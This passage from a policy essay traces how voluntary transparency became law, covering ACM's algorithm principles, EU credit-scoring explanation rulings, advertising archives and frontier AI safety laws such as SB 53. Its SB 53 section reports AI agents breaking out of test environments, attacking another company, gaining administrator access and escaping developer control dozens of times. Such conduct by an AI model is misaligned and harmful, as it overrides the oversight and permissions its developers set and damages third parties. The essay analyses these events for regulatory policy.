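| Testing for discrimination | Calculate error rates for different groups | Test routinely; publishing the results "is encouraged" | No duty to publish results |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | None | Orders, fines and compensation |

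The professionals asked for more than the GDPR does in two respects. They included decisions in which an algorithm only advises a person, and they wanted tests for discrimination, which explaining a single refusal cannot replace.

But the principles are not binding. ACM's make institutions responsible for an algorithm's decisions "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how it reached them. An institution could therefore follow ACM's principles while using a system it cannot explain, as long as it accepts responsibility for mistakes.

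### Whether the professionals led or followed

In 1978, France gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing whose results were used against them. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a similar right across the Union, giving people access to the "logic involved" in automated decisions. The GDPR, adopted in April 2016, kept that phrase and added the word "meaningful".

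Diakopoulos and Friedler presented their group's principles in MIT Technology Review in November 2016, and ACM published its own in January 2017. ACM's European policy committee joined a shared statement that May, according to ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). Hadfield says the GDPR contains perhaps the first regulation of AI, and counts 84 statements of AI principles worldwide by 2019. By then, France had required explanations of automated decisions for about four decades.

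Simson Garfinkel, who co-chaired the working group responsible for ACM's principles, wrote in American Scientist (2017) that they were modelled on the fair information practices that privacy regulators had developed over the previous 40 years. The professionals therefore took their approach to explanation from the law.

Computing professionals had some influence on those older practices, however. In 1973, a US government advisory committee chaired by the computer scientist Willis Ware produced an early and influential version. ACM hoped to repeat that success. An article in Communications of the ACM offered the seven principles as material for self-regulation, or as a basis for law if policymakers decided they needed one. It added that self-regulation works only when there is consensus on standards. At least one company, the contract-analysis start-up Legal Robot, voluntarily based its public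 transparency report on the principles.

The professionals have a better claim to have led on training data and record-keeping. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias and to design the systems to keep logs. ACM had asked for similar measures seven years earlier. That doesn't prove ACM influenced the Act, because the European Commission also had its own expert group, which published voluntary guidelines in 2019. According to *On the path to the future*, an article on the Act's first draft, when people consulted about those guidelines asked what would happen to companies that ignored them, the Commission answered that following them was purely voluntary.

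In a new statement, ACM (2022) went beyond encouragement and called on policymakers to mandate audit trails, the records that let an outsider reconstruct how a system reached a decision.

### Who has to explain a credit score

For years the European right to know the "logic" of a decision did little for people with bad credit scores. In Germany most scores come from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. In 2014 the country's Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep the weights in its formula secret. SCHUFA also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so an applicant could ask both companies and still not get a full explanation.

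The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023, in a case brought by a woman who had been refused a loan. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA must therefore provide the explanation in such cases. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the court did not settle how much a scoring company has to explain.

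It did so in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

Until this ruling, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. The court found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. She needs to know this to contest the decision. The company must provide the explanation even if the system is complex.

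The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since few people could follow either. It suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

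This kind of explanation can be more useful than a list of reasons. From it, the applicant in the earlier Shapley example could learn that fixing either of her two problems would be enough. An American refusal notice need not include this information.

A short explanation is hard to check, though. CK could not have told from the phrase "equal weighting" whether Dun & Bradstreet had described its method correctly. The CJEU required the bureau to explain the difference between the good result it had reported to her and the bad one it had apparently given the phone company, but did not give her the right to inspect the formula herself.

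### Trade secrets

A company that considers part of an explanation a trade secret must now show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant can see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would expose a business secret. The CJEU ruled this out because each case needs its own assessment.

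ACM's principles contain a similar compromise, which allows companies to give only "qualified and authorized individuals" access to sensitive training data. The important difference is that the principles let a company judge for itself whether secrecy is justified, while the GDPR requires it to persuade someone else.

That protection can be slow, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and CK had to sue again. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the 2019 decision, and the case then returned to Vienna.

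German applicants also struggled to prove that a lender had relied heavily on their score. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes a man who in 2023 received a table of every score SCHUFA had sent out about him in the past year. In answers to the same bank, his estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, with no explanation. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice made cases like his easier to bring by allowing applicants to rely on the fact that the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. The court also required an intelligible explanation, but ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that four cases must go back to the court in Dresden.

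### How SCHUFA changed its score

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a simpler score. It adds up points for twelve criteria to give a total from 100 to 999, according to the consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026). The business information association BIIA reported that SCHUFA had planned to launch the score in late 2025 but postponed it until more companies were using it.

Two months after the launch, Germany enacted a law on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the text. The table separates what SCHUFA had to do from what it chose to do.

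| Change | Did the law require it? |
|---|---|
| Replacing six scores for different industries with one | No |
| Basing the score on twelve criteria with points for each | No. The CJEU required an intelligible explanation but left the method of scoring to the company |
| Explaining a score that a lender relied on heavily | Yes, under the GDPR |
| Telling people on request which criteria affect their score most, and the weights of those criteria | Yes, from 20 November 2026 |
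| Telling people on request what their score means and who received it | Yes, from 20 November 2026 |
| Leaving out name, age and sex | Yes, from 20 November 2026, though SCHUFA said the new score already left them out |
| Leaving out addresses, social network data and payments into and out of bank accounts | Yes, from 20 November 2026 |

The redesign was formally voluntary, but SCHUFA was under heavy legal pressure. Blasek (2025), in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, attributes the company's transparency initiative to criticism of its score as a black box, the CJEU's rulings and the draft of section 37a. The German cabinet had approved a first version in February 2024, two months after the SCHUFA ruling. The draft lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed, and the next government revived it.

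When SCHUFA launched the new score, a ruling already bound the company and the bill was well advanced, so the score did not forestall the law. Industry also had a reason to want legislation. If a score is an automated decision, the GDPR prohibits it unless an exception applies, and section 37a provides one. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the aim of giving companies legal certainty but objected to the complete ban on address data.

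This complicates the simple model of forestalling, in which an industry prefers to have no law. SCHUFA's business needed a law, and in return the company had to accept a duty to disclose the kind of weights that a German court had let it keep secret in 2014.

Some consumers have found the new score less clear than SCHUFA intended. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv, collects complaints from March to May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. Others lost points for changing banks or phone companies to save money. Some who asked SCHUFA why their rating had fallen received only general information. The federation chose striking cases, so they do not show how common these problems are, but they suggest that people can know a score's criteria and still not understand why their own result changed.

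A person may also receive an explanation of a score that her lender does not use. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 per cent of the companies that bought the industry scores use the new score, and SCHUFA expects about half to use it by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before they switch. American home buyers had a similar problem when Equifax sold them a score but their lender relied on another bureau.

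### The AI Act's right to explanation

The GDPR's right covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A lender could avoid it by having an employee make a genuine decision with the help of a score, as long as she did not rely on the score too heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many such cases. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system's use must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing creditworthiness. The duty to explain falls on the company that used the system, not the one that built it, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

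The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include a right to an explanation, which the European Parliament added in 2023. *On the path to the future* had criticised the proposal for leaving transparency largely to voluntary ethics, which would let companies decide when a person could ask for reasons.

The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal left Article 86's start date unchanged. On that timetable, the right to an explanation has formally existed since August 2026, but a lender could argue that it has no practical effect on credit decisions until December 2027. Meanwhile, the EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20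 November 2026, lets borrowers ask a lender to explain a credit assessment that involved automated processing.

### Advertising labels and archives

Voluntary transparency came before regulation in online advertising. Google began explaining its advertisements in 2011, and Facebook introduced a "Why am I seeing this ad?" link in 2014. No law required either company to label each advertisement in this way.

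Public archives came later and under more political pressure. After revelations that Russian groups had bought advertisements around the 2016 American election, three senators introduced the Honest Ads Act in October 2017. It would have required large platforms to keep a public file of political advertisements. Facebook endorsed the bill in April 2018 and opened an archive in May, and Google and Twitter opened theirs that summer. Congress never passed the bill. The archives may have made it seem less urgent, but many American bills fail even when companies take no voluntary action.

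Andreou and colleagues tested Facebook's labels in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018) by buying advertisements aimed at people they had recruited, so they knew the true targeting. They found that the labels were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. If an advertiser had chosen several characteristics, Facebook showed only one, and it tended to pick the most common. Someone targeted for an interest in a medical condition and for using a mobile phone might learn only about the phone. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a very common one.

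The archives also had gaps. *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, 2020) found that more than half of the pages with political advertisements in Facebook's American archive had never stated who paid for them. Facebook relied largely on advertisers to declare political advertisements, and it was poor at detecting undeclared ones. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) estimated that Facebook missed 61 per cent more undeclared political advertisements than it caught. In the United States, 55 per cent of the undeclared advertisements it flagged were not political.

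Outsiders also depended on Facebook's permission to study the company's advertising. Edelson and McCoy's team at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw, including the targeting information missing from the archive. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying that the extension broke its rules and endangered users' privacy.

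### What the Digital Services Act added

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, made both practices mandatory. The labelling rules cover online platforms except those run by the smallest companies, and the archive rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| | Voluntary version | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A reason chosen by the platform | The main criteria used to select the viewer, how to change them, and who paid |
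| Advertisements archived | Mainly political ones; Facebook also showed others while they were running | All, until a year after they last appeared |
| Targeting in the archive | Facebook showed who had seen a political advertisement, but not whom the advertiser had selected | The main criteria for including or excluding people |
| Access for researchers | At the platform's discretion | A searchable archive open to automated queries, and a right for approved researchers to request other data |
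| Penalty | None | Up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover |

The platforms' example probably influenced the law. In 2018 Facebook, Google and Twitter signed an EU code of practice on disinformation, promising to make political advertising more transparent. The Commission reviewed the code in September 2020, found the results uneven and proposed the Digital Services Act three months later. By then the Commission could point to working labels and archives, so platforms could hardly argue that these were impossible to build. This fits the claim that voluntary transparency is a step towards regulation, although the law mattered most where it differed from what companies had done.

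The Act took some of its wording from older law. Its preamble calls for "meaningful explanations of the logic used" to select an advertisement's audience, which echoes the GDPR and, through it, the 1995 directive. Data protection law therefore supplied much of the standard for what the link beside each advertisement should explain, although the idea of the link came from the platforms.

Legal duties have not made every archive useful. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including an advertising archive that was slow to use and did not show who had paid for the ads. On the same day it accepted TikTok's binding promises to improve its archive. Under the voluntary system researchers could complain about such faults, but nobody could order a company to fix them.

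A company can also respond to a disclosure rule by stopping the activity the rule covers. A separate EU regulation on political advertising, with stricter rules on labels and targeting, took full effect in October 2025. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply.

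## From company safety frameworks to frontier AI laws

Online platforms voluntarily explained their advertisements for about a decade before the Digital Services Act required it. Safety frameworks went from voluntary to mandatory much faster. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, made them compulsory for the largest developers. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Of all the cases in which voluntary practice and legal duty came to match, this one best supports the claim that voluntary transparency is a precursor to regulation, although governments were also involved in the voluntary stage.

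### How the frameworks began

The promises in a safety framework are mostly conditional. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It then describes how it will test for that ability and which safeguards it will have in place before a model reaches it. OpenAI published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

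Governments encouraged companies to publish safety frameworks almost from the start. Before the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, an idea that had begun with one company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. No law required most of these documents, but governments that could later regulate the companies had asked many of them for one.

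### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California first tried to pass a frontier AI law in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers write and publish a safety protocol, much like a company's safety framework. It would also have banned the deployment of dangerous models, required audits and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts to advise him.

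*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, offered principles based on an ethos of "trust but verify" and took no side on particular bills. Under these principles, companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and others could check them.

Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law on 7 July. The law would require the largest developers to publish a framework and a system card, and would make it illegal to lie about compliance. Two days later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a narrower bill, into a transparency bill. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credits the governor's working group for the new provisions. Two days is too short for Anthropic's proposal to have produced the amendments. More likely, the company and the senator both drew on the working group's report and existing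 safety frameworks, and each may have known what the other was planning.

In August 2025 OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Voluntary commitments would then have satisfied the state law. The legislature accepted only a small part of this. Under SB 53 the state can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard, but only for reporting incidents.

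The bill lost some of its stricter parts before it became law. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version that required annual outside audits from 2030, a date meant to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require such audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

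Much the same happened in New York. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences "minor but meaningful". The final law lacks an audit requirement, which *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says New York "quietly stripped" after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence. Illinois included an audit requirement in SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026.

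### What the laws require

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of the California law, which is short enough to follow step by step.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It must also report serious incidents.

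The next table compares these duties with the voluntary practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring the other two, so the last column mainly covers the differences.

| Subject | Voluntary practice | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that chose to take part | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds; New York exempts universities doing academic research |
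| Safety framework | Published by leading developers from 2023 | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; justify material changes | Both require one, Illinois from January 2028 |
| System card | Common, but sometimes late or missing | A report no later than the model's release; a system card counts | Close to California's |
| Outside checks | Some companies invited testers | Describe the use of outsiders; no duty to have an audit | New York: no audit. Illinois: a yearly independent audit from January 2028 |
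| Incident reports | The company decided whom to tell | To the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New York: within 72 hours. Illinois: also required |
| Whistleblowers | Company policy, if there was one | Protection for staff who manage the risk of serious incidents | New York: none in this law. Illinois: protection from January 2027 |
| False statements, or breaking one's own framework | No specific penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois: the yearly audit checks whether the company kept to its framework |

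KPMG (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws provision by provision and finds the same revenue threshold in each. New York's law also sets up an office to oversee developers. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the states appear to have intentionally coordinated their laws, with each adding a piece. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force, because the first duties in New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027.

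### How the state checks a promise it did not write

Suppose a developer's framework says that outsiders will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but the developer releases a model without the test. This would have risked some bad press under the 2023 White House pledge or the Seoul commitments, but it breaks the law under SB 53 because the developer did not follow its own framework.

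The company would also have trouble hiding this. It has to state in its report on the model how far outside evaluators were involved. Leaving that out would make the report incomplete, and inventing a test would be a false statement about the company's compliance, each of which is a separate violation. An employee whose job is to manage such risks can tell the attorney general, who can then sue, and the company may not punish the employee for doing so.

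This solves some of the problems that made the earlier pledges hard to enforce. A large developer now has to publish its report by the day of release, so a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be unlawful. SB 53 also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including in later rounds of training, so a company can no longer skip the report just by saying that a model is not at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

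A developer can still revise its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the company had a good reason for the redactions.

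SB 53 lets each company decide what to promise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in its September analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. If the developer in the example had promised outside tests "where appropriate", it could have lawfully skipped them. The company also decides which abilities count as dangerous and how much danger it will accept, and the state has no power under SB 53 to stop a release.

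A penalty for broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Lawyers who review a framework will want to replace "we will" with "we may", because vague commitments are easier to comply with. Anthropic's decision to turn some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry is the kind of change this incentive would produce, although Anthropic gave a different reason for it. There is only weak pressure in the other direction. A framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a company that falls well behind its rivals must at least discuss their practices.

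The $1 million penalty is small for the companies that face it. It equals 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. A company that trains a frontier model and earns less than $500 million has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the law's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A start-up with a very capable model could therefore ignore both duties without risking a fine under that clause.

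Critics disagree about how serious these gaps are. The law requires developers to publish the results of their assessments and allows fines if they don't do what they said they intended, so Stanford Law School understates it in concluding that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The objection in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is harder to answer. The law holds companies to their commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check whether they keep them, so enforcement depends on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

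The law may bring in fewer whistleblower tips than its drafters first intended. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes how late amendments narrowed the employees it protects to those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices that a test was never run is not in this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects her, but that can encourage her to report the problem only if she knows about it.

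The annual audit in Illinois is meant to close this gap. An auditor who compares a company's framework with what the company did can catch a broken promise that no employee reports, but can do little about a promise that was too weak when the company made it.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends leaving standards open, arguing that this allows experiments and lets legislators base later rules on demonstrated risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to oppose audits, which can check compliance with whatever tests a company has chosen.

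### How much of the text came from companies

The California legislature left better evidence on this question than the legislators who dealt with credit scoring. In the opening findings of SB 53, it states that the major developers had already voluntarily made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". It adds that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and that reporting therefore had to become mandatory. The legislature thus presented the law as building on the voluntary practice and correcting its failings.

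The operative clauses fit this account, since their thresholds, the safeguards tied to them and the yearly reviews all resemble those in the documents companies had been publishing since 2023. A developer can comply by putting the required information in its ordinary system card. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into something the public can enforce.

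The rest of the law has less basis in voluntary practice. No company had promised to pay a fine for breaking its framework or to report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Developers had mostly not published the risks of models they used only internally. For these parts, the legislature relied on the working group, whose report drew on the history of other industries as well as on AI.

Voluntary practice also does not explain why the law goes no further than it does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the focus on transparency in that summer's bills partly to the fight over SB 1047, and noted that the bills dropped its most controversial provisions, such as developer liability. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had compulsory frameworks a year earlier, along with audits and deployment bans. The companies' existing frameworks made a transparency law easy to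 write, and the veto left it as the only kind likely to pass.

New York changed its act to match California's, and Illinois copied both, so the three laws should not be counted as independent confirmations. The laws now influence voluntary frameworks too. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a new voluntary "Frontier Governance Framework" designed expressly to align with the three states' requirements.

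There is therefore strong evidence that company frameworks supplied the form and much of the vocabulary of the laws' central clauses, but much weaker evidence that the laws exist because of them. Wiener was trying to regulate frontier AI in early 2024, when only a few developers had a framework, and he would probably have tried even if none had. His bill might then have had to describe a safety protocol from scratch, and opponents could have said that nobody knew how to write one.

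### The European code of practice

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it is based on binding duties in the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, and developers who sign it commit to writing a safety framework, producing a report on each model and giving notice of serious incidents.

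Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has the same legal duties as the others, but must show the European Commission in some other way that it meets them.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not simply for breaking the code. However, a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest way to show that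 it has obeyed the law.

European fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU also covers more models, because its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, as Crowell & Moring points out.

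However, the public will usually learn more about a model from the Californian documents. Under the code, developers send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where these are needed to deal with a risk. European officials may therefore know more about a model than Californian officials do. By contrast, SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks and the results for each model on their websites. The material kept confidential is mainly incident reports and summaries on internal use.

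CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws. Meanwhile, the federal government has opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI.

### The first year of SB 53

The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not have to report the attack because the state found that it fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

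The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone is killed or injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind requires no injury, but a model must deceive its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and outside a test designed to provoke deception. Nobody was hurt when hundreds of agents attacked another company for two and a half days, and the damage was far below $1 billion, though the attack might sound like what the drafters were worried about.

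The public learned of the attack, the most important incident of SB 53's first year, because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days, and SB 53 did not require any of the three companies to do so.

It did not do enough, according to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that he opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. He sued in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times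 during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI disclosed the incident that the victim had already discovered and was much less open about the others. One would expect such selective disclosure from a company that decides for itself what to report. With a lower threshold, SB 53 would have given the state at least a short description of each qualifying incident within 15 days, without a subpoena.

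The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. But one of its central claims, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies", is close to what SB 53 penalises. SB 53 covers only promises about catastrophic risk, as it defines the term, so a prosecutor may find an older, broader statute more useful. Thierer's argument that existing consumer law can hold developers to their promises looks stronger after this case than it did when the White House pledge left out the Federal Trade Commission. However, Bonta could accuse OpenAI of misleading the public only because the company had made public statements about its safeguards.

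OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes. It wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, before anyone outside can use them. It defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. An attack on the developer's own systems would not, although Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI proposed addressing that danger separately, through stronger security requirements during development.

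Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at the same time, as are recommendations from the state's Department of Technology on whether to change the definitions of who is covered. The law doesn't require the department to reconsider what counts as an incident.

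In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting such laws into practice. It treats SB 53 as a critical first step and says California still needs to improve its means of evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the guide's writers, co-led the working group whose report shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic. Another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These ties make their sympathy for the law's design unsurprising and give more weight to the gaps they concede.

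Better evaluation requires qualified people. California's legislators had thought auditors would need until 2030 to be ready, while Illinois expects them by 2028. Johnson (2026) gives a reason for urgency in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reporting that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

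Automated research is the hardest of the three to fit into current law. SB 53 recognises a catastrophic risk only where a model could cause mass harm by helping to make a weapon, by carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or by escaping its developer's control. A model does none of these things merely by doubling the speed of its developer's research. METR could estimate such a speed-up at Anthropic only because the company chose to let METR's staff in.

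## Who gains when company practice becomes the legal standard

SB 53 turned a practice that Anthropic had begun into a duty for every large developer, and Anthropic supported the law. Such a company can gain because its rivals have to spend money that it has already spent, and because legislators may set the requirement at a level it already meets. The law may also leave out anything the company has never disclosed, because the drafters had no document to copy.

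### When a company wants its rivals regulated

In the forestalling model, companies exceed legal requirements to avoid a stricter law. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) explains why a company might exceed them to bring about a stricter law.

His model has two firms and a government that wants the best result for society but doesn't know how expensive a cleaner technology is. The firms know, and one, the leader, can use the technology more cheaply than its rival. The government would require the technology if it were cheap but not if it were expensive, and its initial estimate of the cost is too high for it to do so. The leader would gain from a law in either case, because the rival's costs would rise by more than its own. The government therefore has no reason to believe the leader if it merely announces that the technology is cheap, but adopting the technology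 early is more convincing.

The table rescales Denicolò's numerical example so that each firm earns 100 when neither uses the technology.

| | Technology is cheap | Technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit if it adopts early and alone | 100 | 56 |
| Leader's profit under the law | 156 | 127 |
| Rival's profit under the law | 25 | 14 |

If the technology is cheap, early adoption costs the leader nothing and the law then adds 56 to its profit. If the technology is expensive, early adoption costs the leader 44 and the law adds only 27, so the leader gains from bluffing (adopting early to make the technology look cheap) only if the period under the law matters to it at least 1.65 times as much as the period before. Below that figure, early adoption is a reliable sign of low cost and the government is right to legislate. Above it, the leader sometimes bluffs, and the government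 sometimes passes a law that does more harm than good.

Denicolò sees this pattern in California's petrol rules of 1992. The oil industry's association opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the regulators to base their standard on it. The industry later became more concentrated. DuPont likewise broke with other producers of chlorofluorocarbons in the mid-1980s and lobbied for tighter rules on them. It held patents on substitutes and gained market power when the rules came.

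The objection that a rule raises rivals' costs is weaker for disclosure laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic supported and OpenAI opposed, than for compulsory testing, security requirements or licences. Any developer can read Anthropic's safety framework online and write its own, whereas DuPont's rivals could not simply copy its substitutes. A disclosure law also mostly adds the cost of preparing documents, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, while a petrol standard raises the cost of every litre.

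Those heavier rules could keep newcomers out. In Denicolò's second example, a newcomer could comply as cheaply as the established firm, but the law lowers its expected profit below the initial investment needed to enter the market. The established firm accepts higher costs and keeps the market to itself.

### When the leader weakens the standard

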